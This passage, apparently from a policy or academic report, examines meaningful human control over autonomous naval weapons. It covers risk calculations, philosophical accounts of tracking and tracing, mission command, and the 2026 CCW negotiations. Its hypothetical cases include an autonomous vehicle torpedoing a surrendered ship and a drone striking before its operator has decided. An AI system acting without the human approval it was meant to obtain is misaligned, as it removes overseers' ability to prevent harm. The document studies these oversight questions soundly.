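A computer can go through that many quickly, although repeated phases would add more. Brutzman and colleagues tested example sequences for this mission but left automatic testing of every choice in every mission for later.

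They represented all four missions in the simulator and concluded that people can keep control over long distances and periods. That conclusion went further than their demonstration, which showed that people and machines could read the same orders, software could find certain errors in them, and a simulated craft could follow them. They had yet to run trials at sea.

A simulation can show that a craft holds fire after classifying a ship as neutral, but it cannot show how often real sensors would classify the ship correctly in rough water. Brutzman and colleagues reject using machine learning to apply the laws of war, but accept that it may help identify ships. A mission's orders could therefore be perfectly predictable but depend on identifications that are much less so.

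One proposal would qualify craft at four levels, much as navies qualify sailors. A craft would start with lifesaving tasks close to its commander and would have to reach the highest level before it could use lethal force where an enemy may be deceiving it. This is sensible, but a craft that qualified with a human confirming its targets would need a separate test before operating without that confirmation.

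### How much tighter limits help in case C

The ship positions that the commander knew at launch are useless by the fifth day, so the limits must make an attack acceptable without that information. Narrower limits reduce the danger because the vehicle meets fewer ships that it might mistake for its target, and other facts have less time to change.

Suppose that 20 protected ships a day pass within the vehicle's range, and that its software mistakes one in 1,000 of them for the target. If the vehicle meets n such ships and the chance of a mistake is p each time, the chance of at least one mistake is:

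1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Limits | Protected ships met | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days, whole area | 200 | 18% |
| Two days, whole area | 40 | 3.9% |
| Two days, half the area | 20 | 2.0% |
| The same, with a target description ten times as reliable | 20 | 0.2% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that half the area contains half the traffic and that mistakes are independent. The second assumption is weaker, because a freighter whose engine matches the stored signature will match it every time it passes. A limit on scale, such as allowing the vehicle to fire only one torpedo, prevents it from repeating the mistake.

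A ceasefire is different because it makes every attack wrong, even one on the intended ship. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that the war will end, the chance that it ends during a ten-day patrol is 9.6 per cent, against 2 per cent for a two-day patrol. Better target recognition or a smaller area would not change these figures. Only a shorter patrol or some way of reaching the vehicle, such as a daily radio permission, would help.

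Surrender is harder still to plan for, because a crew may surrender an hour after the vehicle's launch or on the ninth day. The commander could forbid attacks on ships that have stopped, since a motionless warship may have surrendered or be unable to fight. This rule would protect some crews, but not a crew that has surrendered and is sailing under escort to its captor's port.

A neutral warship of the same class as the target would match any description based on sound. The commander can keep the patrol away from neutral ships already known to be nearby, but another may arrive on the fourth day. Choosing the patrol area well reduces this risk the most, because few neutral ships have reason to wait outside an enemy naval base in wartime.

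A two-day patrol in such a place, with one torpedo, a narrow target description and a timer that disarms the vehicle, would leave the commander with fairly few possible attacks to judge. The ten-day patrol in case C leaves far more, and the commander cannot plausibly claim to have considered them all.

### Whether choosing when and how is control

Albrecht and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, would reject even the shorter patrol. Their 2024 paper compares three methods of oversight from the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI. A human can intervene in every decision, can monitor the system, or only decides when and how to use it. The guidelines call the third method "human-in-command". Albrecht and colleagues consider it incompatible with meaningful human control because nobody controls the system's individual decisions after deployment, or is close enough to them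 to be responsible for the harm.

Poor underwater communications make the two stricter methods impossible for some missions, even if the navy is willing to use them. For vehicles on those missions, Albrecht and colleagues accept that evidence of safety may be enough where the ethical stakes are lower, which would presumably include mapping the seabed. But if weapons require meaningful control, the researchers would allow software only to support human decisions or to take over parts of the work that are not ethically critical.

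Ekelhof's account of targeting provides a reply, although it came six years earlier. If control is spread across the planning of an attack, a person can make the important decision hours before the weapon strikes and still be responsible for it. By the time the F-16 pilot's bomb is falling, people have already made all the ethical decisions.

Each side is right about some weapons. "When and how to use it" covers a commander who sends a weapon into a small, empty area for ten minutes to hit the only warship there. The software has almost no role in choosing the target, so it would be odd to deny that the commander controlled the attack. The phrase also covers a commander who sends a weapon out for ten days to attack anything that matches its target description. The objection holds there, because the software selects which ship to sink. A fair test is whether the commander could have described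 the attack at launch in enough detail to judge it. The vehicle in case C fails because the commander could not have said which ship it would attack, on what day, or what else would be nearby.

### Limits in a crowded strait

In case A, the commander's orders are recent, but the strait is much less suitable for control by limits alone. Ferries and fishing boats use it, so it falls outside the situations for which the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks. A purpose-built naval attack boat is military by nature, while a converted speedboat becomes a military target only through its use, and the drone may be unable to distinguish the two. Because the link works, an operator can feasibly look at the boat, so the navy has no good reason to rely on advance instructions. The limits are still useful as a second barrier, for example by barring the drone from firing into the ferry lane even if a hurried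 operator approves.

In case B, jamming leaves the drone with only the limits set before launch. Its orders are still recent, but the commander could not have judged this boat in advance, since it may belong to the enemy or to a smuggler. The Ethical Control scheme would treat the absence of a required human order as an exception, and the drone would hold fire. Brutzman and colleagues warn that a single missing message, such as one giving human permission, can invalidate everything that follows.

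The commander could still write a narrow exception for incoming missiles into the orders. A missile is military by nature, so the commander can make most of the operator's judgements before launching the drone. But the orders should forbid the drone from firing if a crewed aircraft could plausibly match the description of a missile.

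## Responsibility across design, command and use

A commander who sets limits before launch may still be surprised by what the weapon attacks, and someone then has to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, treat control and responsibility as a single problem. On their account, a weapon is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions:

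- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The "system" includes people and procedures as well as the machine. A drone that cannot recognise a ferry may still satisfy the tracking condition if its operator can recognise one and the drone obeys the operator. Operator approval is therefore one way to meet the condition, but not the only one.

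### Where the two conditions come from

Both conditions adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. To be responsible, a person needs "guidance control", meaning that the process behind the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person may act on reasons that are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, so they apply similar requirements to the people and the machine together.

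The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, a person knows something when they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Likewise, a weapon system should register children near a target if they are there, not register them if they are absent, and change its behaviour accordingly.

Good test results do not prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow in the background. A naval classifier could similarly rely on background noise to identify enemy frigates if all its recordings of them came from one noisy harbour.

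Tracing comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because of an earlier decision to drink and then drive.

### Why control needs no live link

If responsibility can rest on an earlier decision, nobody has to be in contact with the weapon when it attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view, which they attribute to Peter Asaro and others, that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They partly agree with Roorda, who argued that NATO's targeting procedures could provide enough human control. Under those procedures, commanders would use a weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and they would be culpable if they ignored the procedures.

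They argue against Roorda that following a procedure does not guarantee understanding. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, how easily an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off immediately, which is not possible in case C.

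The account also gives little support for using such weapons now. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that existing robots could not track what the law of war requires, and that a weapon attacking unsupervised in an unpredictable environment would not be under meaningful human control. They left open whether future weapons could be under such control.

### A ship that surrenders after launch

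Suppose that in case C the enemy warship surrenders on the fourth day of the vehicle's patrol. On the fifth day, the warship is sailing under escort to its captor's port when the vehicle detects the ship's engines, matches their sound to the stored signature and torpedoes it. One can identify what the vehicle was tracking by asking which facts would have changed its behaviour.

| Fact that matters morally | Would the vehicle have acted differently? |
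|---|---|
| The ship is not of the target class | Yes, if it sounds different |
| The ship is outside the permitted area | Yes, if the vehicle has estimated its own position correctly |
| The time limit has passed | Yes |
| A fishing boat is alongside | Only if the vehicle can hear the boat and has orders to wait |
| The crew have surrendered | No, because the engines sound the same |
| The war has ended | No, unless the navy can reach the vehicle |

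The vehicle tracks the commander's reasons for choosing this class of ship and this area, but not the reason against killing people who have surrendered.

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) helps explain how a vehicle can follow its orders exactly and still go wrong. It distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as a driver's intention to brake now, from more distant ones, such as the plan to get home safely. A self-driving car might respond perfectly to the first kind and fail to respond to the second. The underwater vehicle carried out its immediate instruction, but the broader purpose was presumably to stop the warship from fighting, and the surrender had already achieved that.

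Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it, because the weapon serves that commander's reasons. An awkward consequence is that a commander who did not care about surrender would control the underwater vehicle better than a conscientious one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control does not make an attack right, and that people may disagree about whose reasons a system should track. For weapons, a treaty could settle that question by requiring them to respond to the law of armed conflict, whatever the commander wants.

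Changing the surroundings can also improve tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. In the naval example, the navy cannot reach its vehicle, but it knows the patrol area and could keep captured ships out.

### Designer, planner and commander

Three people might meet the tracing condition in this example. The designer knows that the vehicle recognises ships by sound and cannot detect a surrender, but assumes that commanders will allow for this and feels no responsibility for particular attacks. The planner chose the area and the ten days, and knows where captured ships will sail, but believes the vehicle can recognise them. The commander accepts responsibility for whatever the vehicle does, but relied on a briefing with the line "attacks only enemy warships".

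Together, they know enough to prevent the attack. But tracing fails because no one person both understands the vehicle's limits and expects to answer for its actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven identify a responsibility gap in a similar case, where programmers know a weapon's limits but commanders overestimate what it can do.

The result changes if the designer warns the commander in writing that the vehicle will attack a surrendered ship, and the commander launches it anyway. The commander then satisfies both parts of tracing. The vehicle still fails tracking, so it is not under meaningful human control, but investigators know whom to question.

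That does not mean the commander has committed a crime. Driving drunk is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, whereas accepting a small risk of a mistaken attack may be lawful. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) distinguishes three senses of responsibility. People are *accountable* if they deserve blame or praise, and *answerable* if they can explain or justify what happened. An action is *attributable* to them if it reflects their own values.

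Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people who give an AI agent its instructions in advance owe an explanation for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Their main example is an agent that handles someone's correspondence, but the argument also applies to the underwater vehicle. Its commander would have to explain why the patrol lasted ten days and why the navy had no way to call it off. The victims' families would get an explanation this way, but they would not get a conviction.

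Designers also have duties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the user of an automated system to a pilot, who should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will allow them to do what they ought to do. Pilots have to rely on engineers for much of this, so engineers must build systems that pilots can check. A naval designer who hides a vehicle's limits in a technical appendix makes the commander's check unreasonably difficult.

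### Whether anyone can measure control

Critics object that tracking and tracing are too vague to test. Researchers at Delft University of Technology, where the theory originated, acknowledge in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana et al., 2026) that methods for evaluating such control "remain underdeveloped".

They tried one such method on 24 people in a driving simulator. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. In some trials, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel. In others, the automation gave way when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had felt in control, how responsible they had felt, and how well the car had seemed to understand their intentions. The more the automation and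 the driver opposed each other's steering, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them.

George and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence for their method, not as a general finding. A more basic limitation for weapons is that the method measures the experience of control. A supervisor may feel in control of a drone that would ignore an order to stop, and in case C there is no operator whose experience could be measured.

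Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, offer engineers four more concrete properties to design for:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally acceptable situations and stays within it.
- The people and the software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other.
- Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
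- Explicit links connect what the software does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

A navy could check much of this before a patrol. For the underwater vehicle, the moral domain would be a list of waters and situations in which it may operate, excluding those with captured ships nearby. Under the property that responsibility should match ability, the navy could not blame a supervisor on shore for an attack that jamming prevented them from stopping.

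Testers can also measure some of tracking directly. They can give the software pairs of encounters that differ in one morally important fact and compare how often it attacks:

T = P(attack | lawful target) − P(attack | protected ship)

Suppose the vehicle attacks 95 per cent of the enemy warships it meets and 0.1 per cent of the freighters. Its score for telling one from the other is 0.95 − 0.001 = 0.949, close to the maximum of 1. Its score for telling warships that are fighting from warships that have surrendered is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, because it attacks both at the same rate. The test would reveal this flaw before launch, but people would still have to decide which facts to test and what score is good enough.

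Kozlovski points out that the relevant reasons may not favour any single action. If a warship is closing on a convoy while a lifeboat drifts nearby, conscientious officers could disagree about whether to fire, and the software would then have no correct answer to track. The navy can still choose a rule in advance, such as holding fire, but it should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to whoever writes the code. Kozlovski also notes that the theory does not specify how well someone must understand a system. A commander probably does not need to know how the software works internally, but does need to know the situations in which it fails.

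### When everyone has a share of the responsibility

Another objection is that a theory covering designers, programmers, planners and commanders divides responsibility among so many people that no one bears it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces the idea of a responsibility gap to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody can predict what learning machines will do, and notes that Sparrow extended the idea to lethal weapons. It describes a debate between "fatalists", who think nobody can close the gap, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. Proposals for bridging the gap fall between these two positions.

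Part of the disagreement may arise because people are referring to different responsibility gaps. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises four types that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. In a culpability gap, no one is to blame. In gaps of moral and public accountability, no one can explain why the harm happened. In a gap of active responsibility, no one can prevent it. A full investigation of the torpedoed ship might close the two accountability gaps, but it could not close the active responsibility gap, because nobody could reach the vehicle after launch.

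The same paper describes the opposite danger, a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine is blamed for failures elsewhere. The Army board that recommended reprimanding a Patriot officer in 2003 may have blamed the officer in this way. Spreading responsibility more widely is fairer to that officer, but it is not enough on its own.

The best reply to the objection is that tracing requires at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, rather than adding up small shares of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also see tracing as more than a way to assign blame after an accident, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent one. A navy could apply this by naming the person responsible for the signature library, the patrol area and the duration, and requiring one officer to understand how these fit together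 before signing the launch order.

The state can bear responsibility even if no individual does. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the conduct of a state organ, such as a military command, legally counts as the state's own, whoever or whatever carried it out. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would hold states responsible for the harm autonomous weapons cause. Such claims could compensate the families of the dead crew, but they would not punish anyone.

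Criminal law is harder to apply. The same paper calls the missing criminal intent the more stubborn problem, because a machine cannot form intent. It also identifies "temporal displacement", in which the delay between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do. In case C, the delay is five days. A written warning from the designer would make the commander's denial much less convincing.

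### Control over a weapon's life cycle

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, also looks beyond the operator. She begins with an imaginary strike in which an armed drone prompts its operator to approve an attack on a vehicle that will soon enter a residential area. The operator is still deliberating when the drone attacks with one second left, killing six civilians.

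Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control. Human judgement enters at three stages of the weapon's life cycle:

- During design and development, engineers choose the type of software and set the boundaries of its behaviour.
- During operational planning, commanders decide whether to use the weapon in a particular environment.
- During tactical planning and engagement, people plan the attack, and an operator may approve or supervise it.

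In the imaginary strike, someone made the decisive choice before the last stage by allowing the drone to attack without an answer from the operator. The operator might have made a good decision a few seconds later. Earlier choices can also affect operators in less obvious ways. Trabucco suggests that an operator may respond differently to a 95 per cent chance that the target is an enemy than to a 5 per cent chance that it is not, although the two figures are equivalent.

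This view is useful for naval craft because it identifies opportunities for control that do not depend on a communications link, but it is less help in deciding whether a navy has used enough of them. Trabucco does not claim that the three stages together amount to meaningful control, and calls it "a moving target".

Trabucco and the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree about whether accountability is part of meaningful human control. Trabucco considers it important but separate, because it matters after an attack and does not affect how the system behaves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include it because people who expect to answer for a weapon have a reason to take more care beforehand. Their position is stronger for a craft out of contact, since people can take that care only before launch.

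### From control to command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the idea of control. They argue that close supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy, slows decisions and gives the enemy a communications link to attack. They also think it fits badly with how armed forces assign responsibility through command.

Hepworth and colleagues base their model on mission command, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Under their proposal, commanders would treat machines similarly. Software would carry out the mission within tested limits, while humans would keep authority over its purpose. Kate Devitt had already used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a scheme of advance directives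 inspired by those that patients write about their medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do. Bunker had earlier concluded that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative apply only partly. Hepworth and colleagues agree about trust, because a machine cannot trust its commander in return, but they conclude that the other four do apply, although shared understanding becomes "functional confidence" and initiative must stay within bounds.

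The support for these upgrades comes largely from a fictional story. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle, which has orders to stay concealed and to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this afterwards. The story illustrates the idea well, but cannot show that a real vehicle would interpret its orders so sensibly.

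It would also be a dangerous precedent for weapons. The ambulance acts more freely when it loses contact, which is reasonable when waiting could cost the soldier's life. An armed drone that did the same in case B would fire at the boat and seek approval later, when a refusal could not undo the torpedo attack. For lethal force, losing the link should reduce the craft's freedom to act.

Part of the dispute is over definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship with direct oversight and the ability to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require neither, and a machine that reliably followed its commander's intent would largely meet their tracking condition. Command still requires communication, which Hepworth and colleagues name as one of three main design requirements. A commander could brief the vehicle in case C and check its plan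 before it dived, but could not hear from it afterwards.

### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

The comparison with mission command depends on how closely a machine resembles a human subordinate. In a hypothetical case, the order to attack this class of warship goes to a submarine captain instead of the underwater vehicle.

A captain can understand why the order exists, so a competent one who noticed the warship sailing quietly beside a friendly ship would suspect a surrender and investigate. Baum and colleagues explain that delegation between people relies on training, shared professional habits and conversation. A manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters, and correct a misunderstanding. People cannot rely on these channels with an AI agent, so they have to spell out in advance the broader reasons that a human colleague would already know. Hepworth and colleagues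 reply that a machine can have a working model of the mission without human understanding. This may be enough for choosing a route, but the model cannot help when a ship surrenders unless it includes the possibility of surrender.

A captain can also refuse an order. Under military law, people are expected to disobey plainly unlawful orders, so at least two people must be willing to kill survivors before such an order is carried out. Software can also be built to reject an order, as in the Ethical Control project, where violating a constraint stops the mission. But these checks work only in situations that someone foresaw, so if the commander and the programmers all overlook a problem, no one further down the chain will object.

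The prospect of punishment may encourage a captain to take care, and by convicting a captain, a court acknowledges to victims that what happened to them was a crime. Deleting an uncrewed vehicle's software would serve neither purpose. Replacing the captain with a machine also changes the commander's legal position. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points to articles 86 and 87 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol, under which commanders must answer for failing to prevent or punish breaches by people under their command. A machine cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would normally have to prove the commander's own guilt.

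Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use, so there is always a chain of responsibility. People do make those decisions, but it does not follow that any of them knew enough, or acted badly enough, to deserve blame. A navy can still borrow useful habits from mission command, such as stating a patrol's purpose and having the craft repeat its orders before it leaves. It should treat the result as a detailed standing order, not as a subordinate who can share the responsibility.

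### Strict control by default

Tracking and tracing help to explain what went wrong in a particular attack, but a navy also needs rules it can apply beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. Requiring a human to select every target would rule out missile defences that few people find objectionable. Requiring human control only at the planning stage, an approach they associate with the Netherlands, would be too permissive because it separates the state's duty to protect civilians from its ability to influence events, particularly when a weapon searches an area for a long time.

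Their solution is a strict default. A human must select the target, either unaided (level 1) or from alternatives that software suggests (level 2). States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules that consider:

- *what* the mission is, including whether it is defensive, whether people planned the attack on a known target, and whether the target has people inside;
- *where* it takes place, including whether civilians or friendly forces are present;
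- *how* the weapon works, including whether it searches for long periods, learns or operates in a swarm.

For attacks on targets that people chose during planning, they would allow level 3, where a human approves the software's selection after confirming that nothing important has changed. In places without civilians, level 3 is also the minimum for attacks on people or on targets with people inside, because someone can then check whether the enemy are still fighting. Level 4, supervision with a veto, may be enough for purely defensive weapons, such as those that shoot down incoming rockets. Long searches, learned decision-making and swarming are all reasons to prefer levels 1 and 2. They propose no exception that would allow level 5, where nobody takes part after activation.

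A naval rule in this form could read: if a weapon fires only at incoming missiles and no crewed aircraft are nearby, then a supervisor who can abort the attack provides enough human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states might have to tell one another which weapons they want to exempt and why. They would also require both training against automation bias and displays that explain the software's recommendations.

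| Case | Relevant features | Level required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crewed boat found on patrol, civilians nearby, working link | 1 or 2 | The operator may select the boat and attack |
| B | The same, but with the link jammed | 1 or 2 | The drone must hold fire |
| C | Crewed warship found during a ten-day search, no link | 1 or 2, or at least 3 under an agreed exception for waters without civilians | The vehicle must not attack |

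In case A, the default is slightly stricter than the operator approval described earlier. If the operator can only approve or reject a single boat presented by the software, that is level 3. For level 2, the display would also have to show the other vessels and let the operator choose a target or none, which should be possible in the 146 seconds available. The exception for defensive weapons does not apply, even though guarding a strait is defensive in a broad sense, because it covers weapons that stop incoming munitions, not those that fire at crewed boats.

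Case B shows how strict the policy is. Even if states agreed to a level 4 exception for missile defence, that exception would require a supervisor, and jamming has cut the drone's link to its supervisor. The drone could not defend itself against a missile unless states also agreed to an exception for lost links.

Case C would fail even if the warship were the only vessel in the area, because a person would still have to approve the attack, partly to make sure that the warship had not surrendered.

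## What governments have accepted and what they dispute

Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default would need states to agree on a rule and its exceptions, but states in the CCW have agreed on much less. In September 2026, their group of governmental experts (GGE) adopted a report calling for "control and human judgment" over autonomous weapons. States still disagree about whether anyone must be able to reach a weapon after launch. In November, the treaty's members put off deciding whether any new rules would be binding.

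### How "meaningful" dropped out

The CCW works by consensus, so one government can keep a phrase out of its reports. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, the United States found even "human control" extremely problematic in 2019 and had consistently rejected the term. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons, explains that the US government objects to "meaningful human control" because it thinks the phrase implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones.

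Later drafts by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts paired control with judgement and let the amount required depend on the circumstances. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a November 2024 version that would have prohibited using such weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025, the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

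This wording postponed the main disagreement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair was still asking delegates whether people could exercise such control before a weapon selects its target. In case C, people could exercise it only then. In January 2026, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, but some states deny that any such separate obligations exist.

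In the final session, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the debate over the wording. Israel's delegate argued that "human judgment and control", read as a single idea, suggests continuous human control while the weapon operates. Britain's delegate thought that human control was only one of several kinds of control that a force needs. Pakistan's delegate objected that if only the judgement is "human", readers might think that a machine could control itself. Norway's delegate, who regarded "human judgment and control" as already a major concession, was sceptical of the reversal but willing to consider it if the surrounding paragraphs kept the human role. The word "meaningful" had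 been dropped long before, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists an event held alongside the session whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

### Which naval weapons the report covers

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had stopped the clock so that the adoption would count as the 4th. The report contains the group's first agreed characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. Hours before adoption, in a session that the United Nations also transcribed, the chair recorded how the group understood that characterisation.

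The characterisation covers weapons based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. A weapon is not covered merely because it can strike a "specific group of targets", provided that the people planning or carrying out the attack determined that group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If people give the weapon only a class of targets and it determines which members to attack, it is covered.

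Applied to the naval weapons discussed so far, this understanding gives the following results.

| Weapon | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedo fired at a ship the crew has chosen | No, if it can only home in on that ship | People determined the target |
| Torpedo that searches for any ship matching its programming | Yes | People set only a class |
| Moored weapon with stored signatures, such as CAPTOR | Yes | It selects a vessel from a class |
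| Contact mine | Unclear | It explodes on touch and may not "identify" anything |
| Drone in cases A and B | Yes, if its software could attack without approval | Capability counts, even if an operator normally approves |
| Vehicle in case C | Yes | It selects one warship from a class |

The American directive draws the line between a class and a specific group in much the same place. Tan quotes its example of "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". But the directive excludes mines, and it classifies a weapon partly by how its users intend to use it. Tan describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. The Pentagon could class such a drone as semi-autonomous, but it would count as autonomous under the chair's understanding.

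The capability test suits naval craft better because jamming can change how a drone works within seconds. If the drone's software can attack without an operator, only a setting prevents it from doing so once the link fails, and a navy should have to explain that setting. The drawback is that the test also covers many drones that an operator controls closely, but being covered does not make a weapon unlawful. The same drone could comply with the rules in one situation and break them in another.

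### Judging before launch or staying in reach

The chair's proposal in the final week allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of an attack that it would comply with the law. Pakistan's delegate thought that the word "provided" could turn this determination into a substitute for control. A state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if it had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. In the United Nations transcript, the delegate distinguishes care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

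Ireland proposed that people must also keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to require constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible against missiles that arrive within seconds. Norway's delegate read Ireland's wording more narrowly, to mean that people must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. Norway based this reading on the legal duty of constant care, which requires reassessment when circumstances change.

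Israel objected to the chair's version for the opposite reason, arguing that humanitarian law does not require a human determination for each use and that people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and activation. It wanted the paragraph to require a lawful result and leave states free to choose how to achieve it.

Norway's reading resolves Singapore's objection for missile defence, because a ship's crew can normally judge whether the sky is clear before switching the system on, and a missile has no crew who might surrender. The reading is much harder to reconcile with case C. If the war ends on the fourth day, the law requires a new judgement, but the navy has no way to apply it to the vehicle. The daily radio permission described earlier would solve that problem, but it would not help if a crew surrendered on the spot. Under the chair's wording, by contrast, the commander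 could argue that a careful assessment before launch was enough.

The ICRC took a position between the two. Its delegate agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A vehicle out of contact with its operators could meet that standard if its limits were tight enough, but a ten-day search for any ship of a given class probably would not.

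Delegates' accounts of the final report suggest that Ireland did not get everything it wanted. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy's delegate described human judgement and control as exercised directly or indirectly. Neither Italy nor the chair mentioned a duty to keep the weapon within reach. Türkiye had already stated for the record that it did not read the report as requiring constant direct control at every phase or creating any legal standard beyond existing law.

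### Limits on time, area and targets

The chair's draft also listed measures for putting judgement and control into practice, including limits on a weapon's operation. It set no numbers.

| Subject | The draft in the final week | What delegates disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Control may be direct or indirect | Whether people must be able to act on a changed judgement |
| Duration | People can limit it, with no stated maximum | Whether setting a limit is a duty or only an example of good practice |
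| Area | People can limit it, with no stated maximum | The same |
| Target type | People can limit it, but not necessarily to objects that are military by nature | Whether to restore that restriction from an earlier draft |
| Number of attacks | Covered only by the general term "scale" | Whether to name it separately again |

The ICRC's delegate argued in the United Nations debate that all the measures were required for every autonomous weapon, although their details would vary. The delegate described them as a minimum that reflected what armed forces do with existing weapons. Bangladesh's delegate warned that phrases such as "can limit" might make essential safeguards optional. Canada and Israel wanted the flexibility that such phrases allow. Israel considered the measures practical tools for obeying the law in some circumstances, and denied that humanitarian law independently requires human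 judgement and control.

The dispute over the number of attacks matters at sea because some craft carry several weapons. Norway's delegate said that requiring fresh authorisation after a set number of attacks keeps the results in line with what people judged before activation. With a limit of one attack, the vehicle in case C would have to report before attacking again. This would not prevent a first mistake, but it would stop the vehicle from sinking a second ship through the same mistake.

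The final report is weaker than the draft in several respects. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on changing widely supported provisions. The group removed references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. At the preparatory meeting, the chair said that the report still required that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person to have a similar understanding. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France's delegate listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters among the subjects still to be discussed.

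So the report probably does not set a maximum length for a patrol. A navy could keep the vehicle in case C armed for ten days, or a mine for months, and argue that it had considered duration in line with the report. It would still have to obey the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which the report affirms. The report's terms are also too general to specify how many seconds of silence should stop the drone in case B from firing.

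### A mandate without the word "negotiate"

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* reports that the United States proposed a five-year timetable for drafting non-binding guidelines.

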